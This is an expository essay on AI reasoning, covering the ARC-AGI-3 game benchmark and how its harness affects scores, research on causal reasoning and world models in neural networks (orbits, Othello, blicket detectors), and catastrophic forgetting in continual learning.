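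Some of this progress may come from practice. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 identified the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colour code. The model must have been trained on ARC data, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are on the web. This does not show how much of Gemini's score came from practice, but it means the puzzles no longer meet one of the conditions Chollet set in 2019, that nobody should be able to get a good score just by using unlimited training data.

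### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, partly to make that kind of practice harder. It replaces puzzles with small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The player does not know what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

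Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics the player has already met. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for its contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, so knowing the public games is of limited help.

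### Counting actions

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how few actions the player needs, both to find out how the game works and to win it. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the AI used and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

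Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they carry weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 47%

The total score is the average over all the games. It is not a success rate, because an AI that finished every level of every game with 26% more actions than the baseline would score only 63%.

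ARC Prize set the baseline by paying 486 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Between them, they tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions, with one attempt at each game and the same information that the AI models get. About ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

At launch, the baseline for a level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. Three weeks later, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median number of actions among players who completed the level. The foundation had found a level where an unlucky early choice made the best result impossible. It also raised the maximum AI score on one level from 100% to 115%, so that an AI could make up for a single weak level by using fewer actions on others.

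ARC Prize said the changes together added about half a percentage point to scores, but leading models were scoring below 1% at the time. The effect on a strong model could be larger. For example, if the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12, an AI that took 12 would score 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one.

ARC Prize's launch slogan, "Humans score 100%", means that people have collectively finished every game. Any one person would fail many of them. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 complete runs in 342 attempts, or 42%. The 100% for people on the grid puzzles is also a panel's score. Vahdati and colleagues cite studies in which the average person solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

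### From below 1% to 99.9%

The leading models scored very low when the games came out, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, after ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July.

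GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, eight times GPT-5.6's score, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, OpenAI's features |
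|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, because it thought a machine would have to explore much more. It found that brute-force methods do need many more actions, but a leading model plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works.

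Astra's notes suggest how it did this. In a game where the player stretches and shrinks coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it used a single line to record the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Nobody had given Astra this notation. Other models also keep such notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

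When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a small set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a path-finding program, then one for fights and another that predicted patrol movements. A further program compared predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra was doing what Lake and colleagues had called model-building, though with more help than the human players, who had no code or scratch pad.

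### Why the harness matters so much

The two harnesses differ in what information stays available to the model between turns. A game can last hundreds of turns, and each screen has 4,096 cells, so keeping every screen would soon fill the model's context window. Under the standard harness, the model's visible reply carries over from one turn to the next, but its private reasoning does not. If Astra worked out on turn 12 that clicking the grey square rotates the board but left this out of its reply, it would have to work it out again. OpenAI's features, the two settings that had tripled GPT-5.6's score in July, keep that reasoning available.

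The costs in the table fit this explanation. With its memory preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. Without it, scores varied widely and every setting cost more, presumably because the model kept redoing earlier work. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is overstated. Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 with the same standard harness, and that difference must be due to the model. OpenAI's features also contain no knowledge of the games and are useful for any long task. The headline is partly right, because the model could not get the last 37 points without better memory. But people remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next, so the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning was in that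 respect closer to the conditions of the human test.

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. A person had found a strategy that suited the first game, so the score partly measured that person's intelligence. The official leaderboard therefore began without any game-specific harness, and it now separately reports scores with the standard harness and scores with the developers' own features.

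*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a score of about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The score somewhat overstates the system's ability, because the public games are the easiest and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model, keeping the better result. Still, it suggests that models released before Astra could do much of the necessary reasoning if a harness made them organise it.

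Elaborate harnesses are not always better. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's mid-year award for open-source entries with a model of 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running short Python programs. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when left to improvise. Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56% on the games that ARC Prize reserves for the contest. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card. Its agents record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and the entry does not train on the test games.

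The gap between the two harnesses persists in the newest models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's features, the first model to do so, but 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard-harness score, 81.2%. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should manage without special memory features, so by that standard the games are not quite solved.

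### What the scores refute

In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches to the ARC tests and concluded that AI had a fundamental weakness in combining concepts. Their main evidence was that scores fell with each new version of the tests, whatever the method. The best scores they listed were just over 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, both by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and 13% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, GPT-6 had scored at least 95% on all three versions.

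The evidence was weak even in March. ARC Prize designs each version around what current systems cannot do, so scores should fall when a new one comes out. Models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam for a similar reason, because its questions were chosen from those that models had failed. The 13% was also a poor guide to the ability of large models. It came from a 2025 preview with three hidden games, and the system that scored it was a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and then searched through them. The large models of March 2026 scored below 1% on the full test.

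The argument from cost has held up better. Vahdati and colleagues noted that small systems under contest rules scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and suspected that higher spending on expensive models was masking a gap in reasoning. Chen's 91.25% in the next contest weakens that suspicion, though Chen's entry benefited from a year's progress in open models and from methods that others had tuned to the puzzles.

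The scores also show that neural networks can learn a new rule from little evidence, though not that size alone was enough. Models became able to solve the puzzles after developers trained them to reason at length, and became good at the games once they could also manage a long memory. This gives some support to Chollet's argument that training ever larger models on text would not suffice, and less to the view that neural networks would have to be replaced. Not all current models do well at both the puzzles and the games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games, so skill at the grid puzzles does not guarantee skill at exploring, though better memory features might have raised the second score.

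### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, and had warned at the launch that no score on the games would prove AGI. The games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and each have a fixed goal. Chollet reviewed this statement before ARC Prize published it.

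Some readers will see this as moving the goalposts, a complaint Chollet answered in 2019 by arguing that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. ARC-AGI-3 was his organisation's attempt at such a task, and Astra passed it with its memory preserved. But his formula ties intelligence to a particular range of tasks, so a perfect score measures efficiency at learning small, predictable games. It doesn't show how well Astra would learn a job where other people react, the rules change and nobody has defined success. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

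The formula also gives a reason for caution that ARC Prize did not mention. It divides by priors plus experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience, by counting actions. As in the Frostbite comparison, Astra and the human players started with different knowledge. Astra's training text probably included accounts of thousands of video games, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it practised on games like those in the test. The result therefore shows that Astra learned the games in fewer actions than people, but not that it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

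Astra is also still expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Since people finished 42% of their attempts on the public games, a finished game cost about $35, a tenth of Astra's price. The gap would be far larger if we counted only the electricity a brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but Astra's price covers computers and profit as well as power. The cost of a score like o3's on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year, and Astra may need a much smaller fall to become cheaper than a paid player.

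## Planetary orbits and blicket detectors: prediction and causal understanding

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting: it pressed a key and saw what changed. Most of what a neural network learns comes from records instead, such as text and photographs, in which nature or other people did the acting. Lake and colleagues and Marcus complained that a network trained on records finds correlations without their causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this kind of complaint precise by sorting questions about causes into three levels:

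- Association: what does seeing one thing tell us about another? For example, do patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't?
- Intervention: what happens if somebody acts? How many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug?
- Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise? Would this patient, who went without the drug and did not recover, have recovered with it?

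### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Took the drug | Recovered with it | Went without | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

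Patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't, 58% against 72%, yet the drug raised the recovery rate by ten points among severe and mild cases alike. The overall rate was lower because the drug went mostly to severe cases. If doctors gave it to everyone, 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild ones would recover, which is 70% of all patients. If they gave it to no one, 60% would. Pearl writes the recovery rate among patients who took the drug as P(recovery | drug) = 58%, and the rate if everyone were given it as P(recovery | do(drug)) = 70%, where "do" means somebody imposes the drug from outside.

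We can calculate the 70% only by assuming that the illness came first and influenced the doctors' choices. Suppose that in a second hospital the doctors chose patients at random, "severe" describes symptoms a week later, and the drug causes severe symptoms in four out of five patients. The table would be the same, but 58% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug and 72% if no one did. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two hospitals, but a randomised trial would, because it would show that the drug helps patients in the first and harms them in the second.

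A trial still would not answer the counterfactual question. In the first hospital, 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 40% without it. If the drug never harms anyone, then out of 100 severe patients, 40 recover either way, 10 recover only with the drug and 50 never recover. A severe patient who went without the drug and stayed ill would then have had a 10 in 60 chance, or 17%, of recovering with it. But it is also possible that 50 recover only with the drug, 40 only without it and 10 never. A trial would produce the same 50% and 40%, but the patient's chance would have been 50 in 60, or 83%.

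*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that observations almost always leave some questions about interventions open. Different mechanisms can produce identical observations but respond differently to interventions. To answer those questions, a learner needs either data from interventions or some prior knowledge of the mechanism.

Language models complicate the argument because the text they learn from includes reports of other people's experiments. A model can know that aspirin relieves headaches without having given it to anyone, and people know it in much the same way. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, an essay Marcus co-wrote in Communications of the ACM, follows Pearl in calling causal understanding indispensable to human thought, and notes that we take aspirin without understanding the biochemistry. Repeating such facts is therefore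 weak evidence that a model can work out causes. Researchers have looked for that ability in cases where the answer is not in the training data.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This predicts their positions very well but doesn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a gravitational force, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

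They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a list of positions over time. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position very accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law behind the network's answers using symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend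 on distance.

The test was fairer than it might seem. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because heavy and light planets follow the same orbit, so no network could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data, so the network only had to account for distance. A very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

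### The inductive bias probe

Failing to predict forces might only mean that force is an awkward quantity for this network. So Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when its examples leave several open, as when Marcus's networks gave every number an even ending. The probe works as follows:

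1. The researchers choose a world model to look for. It specifies the state of a situation, meaning everything that matters for what happens next. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a small set of examples in which the right answer depends only on the state, through an arbitrary rule.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers to new inputs.
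4. They repeat this with many invented rules, 100 of them for the orbits.
5. They check whether the network, across all the rules, treats situations with similar states alike and situations with different states differently.

Many rules can fit a few examples, so no single answer to a new input is correct, and the probe evaluates only the pattern of the answers. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

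Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, so Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, and the full probe would have cost too much. Instead they gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing numbers without saying that they were forces. Each planet's mass was constant, so the force on it was inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the sun, and one example was enough to work out the rest. Most of the predictions were still poor. This is a much weaker test than the one on the trained network. It used only five solar systems, and it measures whether a model applies physics unprompted as much as whether it has learned any. The models date from mid-2025, so the result does not show how those of late 2026 would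 perform.

### Why ellipses were good enough

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's group had turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It had to learn, for example, that bin 3,000 is close to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit appeared in its internal activity as four blurry clouds. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

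They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding a little random noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. Prediction improved, but the networks still did not find Newton's law. What made the difference was how much of the orbit they could see. If time moves in small steps of length Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

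A planet that moves from position 9 to position 10 in one time step would reach 11 in the next if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches only 10.8, gravity accounts for the missing 0.2. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it, but two positions are too few for that, so a network given only two has to calculate the pull of gravity.

Liu and colleagues confirmed this by using simple formulas to estimate various quantities from the networks' activity, scoring each attempt on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In networks that saw two positions, the estimates scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. In networks that saw 100 positions, they scored about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

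The objection refutes any claim that transformers cannot represent a law of physics, but it does less to weaken the original finding. Every planet in Liu's simulations circled the same sun, so the networks never had to deal with different masses. The researchers looked for the force in the networks' activity but did not repeat the test of adapting them to a new task. They also chose a window of two positions because they already knew Newton's law. The networks with the long window predicted future positions more accurately, so an engineer who judged by accuracy would have kept the networks that used ellipses. This is another case of shortcut learning, although Kepler's ellipses are correct.

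Whether the orbit network has a world model depends on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The ellipses meet that standard for predicting positions. Vafa and colleagues wanted a model that would also work for new purposes, which is closer to what Lake and colleagues meant by model-building. Researchers can get such a model by building in the right assumptions. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network whose design included Newton's laws of motion.

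### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello, in which players place tiles on an 8 by 8 board and flip the opponent's tiles that they enclose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves until it could predict legal ones, without ever showing it a board. According to Richens and Everitt, the researchers found that the network had a representation of the board, which they could extract from its activity with a simple formula. When they altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board, even if it was unlike any in training.

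That last step makes the evidence strong because changing the activity and seeing the predictions change to match is an intervention, in Pearl's sense, on the network itself. Finding the board in the activity shows only an association, since a network might carry information that it never uses.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and nearly all of the networks' preferred moves were legal. The probe tests whether a network gives the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On this test, a trained transformer scored no better than one that had not been trained on Othello. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had learned enough about the board to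 choose legal moves, but had not learned the rest accurately.

One of their own results seems to conflict with this. They also fine-tuned the transformers to answer natural questions about the position, such as which player has more tiles on the board. The one trained on Othello games got 95.6% right, against 75.4% for the untrained one, so learning to predict moves helped it considerably with these questions. The two findings about Othello are compatible if the network tracks the board closely but imperfectly, and if the arbitrary rules in the probe are harder to learn than questions with an obvious meaning.

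### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about what an agent must have learned if it behaves in a certain way, whatever its design or training.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes good decisions even after somebody changes its environment, and knows what the change was, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. The proof finds the point where the agent's decision changes. Take an agent that carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. We tell it that a machine will force rain to fall with probability q, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)·p. Suppose the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 37.5%. Then 0.375 + 0.625·p = 0.5, so the agent's estimate of p must be 20%. Changes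 to other things reveal the causal links. For example, an agent that ignores a barometer once it knows that someone has jammed the needle at "storm" must have learned that barometers do not cause rain.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, covering everything in the environment that affects its success. Its own decisions must not alter the environment, which rules out most games and jobs, although Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this condition. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and can miss weak causal links. The theorem also does not cover rare, finely balanced environments.

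Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do act on their environment. Their agent has to achieve goals made up to n steps long, and its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. They show how to recover the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

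√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the probability P is 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000 steps. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must estimate the probability to within 0.07 if it can handle goals of 1,000 steps. We can find the agent's estimate by offering it two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. For example, it might choose between making a faulty lever work more than 30 times in 100 and making it work 30 times or fewer. Its choice shows whether it expects the lever to work more or less than 30% of the time, and repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

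The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and that its rules do not change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the result to agents that cannot see everything and agents that act partly at random. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error.

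The theorem does not cover an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent need not have learned anything about how its environment works, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract a model from it. The orbit network took no actions and learned only to predict the next position, so these results give no reason to expect it to have discovered gravity. A network that had to steer spacecraft through many solar systems would have been under more pressure to do so.

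Both sides of the argument about deep learning can draw on these theorems. Under these assumptions, flexible intelligence does require causal models, as critics said. But the theorems apply to networks as well as people, so a network that behaves flexibly enough must have such a model, whether or not engineers built one in. Neither theorem establishes whether training will produce such a network. Richens and Everitt stress that no amount of training can teach a causal model that the training data do not determine, which is the problem with the hospital's table. Richens and colleagues also point out that their result shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

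### The blicket detector

Learners who can experiment are not limited to what the records contain. In 2000, the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a simple way to study this, using a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so a child has to try objects on the machine to find out which ones are blickets. Researchers also vary the rule, so that the machine needs either any one blicket (the "either" rule) or two together (the "both" rule).

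Suppose we know that two of four objects, A to D, are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 explanations. If either A or B is enough to turn the machine on, testing objects one at a time quickly identifies the right explanation. A turns the machine on, which leaves three explanations, and then B does too, which leaves one.

If the truth is "both A and B", testing one object at a time cannot find the answer. A does nothing, which leaves nine explanations. B does nothing, which leaves seven, and C does nothing, which leaves six. We then know that the rule is "both", but all six pairs are still possible and no test of a single object can tell them apart, so we have to try combinations. A better first test is to put A and B on together, because either result leaves six of the 12 explanations.

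In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas and colleagues, preschool children were better than adults at learning from evidence that a blicket detector needed two objects together to activate it. Adults tend to assume that either object alone is enough.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5 on the blicket test

Early language models could solve only the simplest cases. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 was told that a machine had turned on for object A and not for object B, and it correctly said that only A was a blicket. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA could not follow the evidence in fuller versions of the task, and suggested that such learning might require exploring the real world and could not come from language alone.

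In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), language models explored a text version of the machine by typing commands to put objects on it or take them off, then answered questions about which objects were blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably worked out the "either" rule but struggled with "both", even when the evidence for it was as strong or stronger. Different prompts and larger models did not remove the bias, and all the models did worse with more objects. Their pattern of conclusions resembled adults' rather than children's, and GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked it up from text that adults wrote.

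A strong prior expectation would produce this bias. Suppose a model begins by considering "either" nine times as likely as "both", then sees evidence that fits "both" three times as well. It should still consider "either" three times as likely, and it may stop exploring. GX-Chen and colleagues tried to flatten this expectation. They had the model propose many explanations, removed duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. They then told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many explanations as possible, and updated the list after each test. In a version with eight objects, the models explored better and did as well on "both" as on "either" when the list contained enough explanations. The model proposed the explanations, but the researchers designed the procedure that made it consider the unlikely ones.

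Newer models need less of this help. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models and a group of adults the same four-object task. Solvers succeeded only if they named exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| Solver | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
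| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Adults who ran their own tests | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally fall short of the best human performers on the "both" rule, but they picked those performers partly for having answered perfectly, so no model could have outscored them. GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the average adult. Its successful runs on the "both" rule took 10.4 tests on average, about as many as successful adults needed (11.2) but more than the six best (8.5). With only 24 runs, GPT-5's exact success rate is uncertain, but it clearly did not have the weakness that GX-Chen and colleagues had found in earlier models and that the smaller models still had.

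Adults in earlier experiments had watched a fixed demonstration, but in this study 102 adults ran their own tests and another 102 watched a recording of someone else's. On the "both" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, against 45% of those who only watched. A third group chose tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Adults can find the unusual rule if the evidence answers the questions they are asking, and it is fairer to compare a model that explores with people who explored than with people who watched.

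### Newer tests of causal reasoning

The blicket task tests whether a model can discover causes, while other tests give the model the causes and require it to work out what follows. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, contains about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question gives figures like those in the hospital's table and a description of what influences what, and the model must work out whether the drug would help if everyone took it. Some questions use invented words so that a model cannot rely on prior knowledge of the subject. GPT-4 answered a little over 60% correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

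More recent studies compare models with people on problems where two causes share an effect. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each have an independent 30% chance of having wetted the lawn. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained rises to 59%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler accounts for the wet lawn. People lower their estimate too little at this last step. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct reasoning, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not lower their estimates.

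*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models and 11 such problems. Most models followed the rules more strictly than people did and did not show the usual human errors. Some of those errors may be sensible, since people seem to allow for unmentioned causes, such as a neighbour with a hose. The models' answers fitted a single causal model best when they reasoned step by step. Their strategies varied more when they answered at once or when the problem included irrelevant text.

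Problems like these leave out the hardest part of causal reasoning in science, thinking of a cause that nobody has mentioned. The blicket machine is just as simple, with a few objects, no chance events and nothing hidden. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes the task harder by adding objects and having the model alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns. It measures how often a model chooses a test that could prove its guess wrong, the habit that helps with the "both" rule.

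*CausalGame* has agents work more like scientists, designing their own experiments and collecting data in games with hidden biases and hidden common causes, which earlier tests of AI scientists were not designed around. In the hospital example, an agent would see the misleading totals of 58% and 72% but no column for severity, and would have to suspect a factor like severity before it could look for it.

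## Training on one task after another: forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that works out how a blicket machine behaves keeps the answer only while it stays in the context window. Making it last requires changing the weights, which can destroy what the network learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it knew them all. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

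Researchers already knew that new training disturbs old learning but had often described the effect as mild or easy to avoid. McCloskey and Cohen thought this was why it had received so little attention.

### Why a step towards task B undoes task A

A network with two weights can show the mechanism. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. In task A the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at 0. Training on A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because x₂ is 0 and so the gradient for w₂ is also 0.

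Training then switches to B, where the network outputs 1 instead of 3. Both inputs are 1, so both weights have the same gradient, 2·(1 − 3) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises each weight by 0.2. The answer on B improves from 1 to 1.4, but the answer on A worsens from 1 to 1.2. The steps continue until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which gives the correct answer on B but 2 instead of 1 on A. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would answer both tasks correctly, but gradient descent does not reach them because the loss measures only the error on B.

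In a real network, every weight contributes to many answers. French argues that this sharing lets networks generalise but also makes them forget. He had tried to reduce the overlap by making a network use only a few units for each pattern. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns, but such networks generalise less well to new examples.

### Replay, separate weights and springs

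The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of A into the training on B. The loss then includes the errors on both tasks, and only the weights 1 and 2 bring it to zero. Replay works well, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, since the stored data must grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

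Another remedy gives each task its own weights. In the example, we would freeze w₁ after task A and let B change only w₂, which would end at 2. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list several such methods in *Continual Learning in Transition*. PackNet removes the weights that a task hardly needs, freezes the rest and uses the freed ones for the next task. Progressive networks add a new subnetwork for each task. Both protect old skills, but PackNet eventually runs out of free weights and a progressive network keeps growing. The system also has to know which task it is facing to use the right weights.

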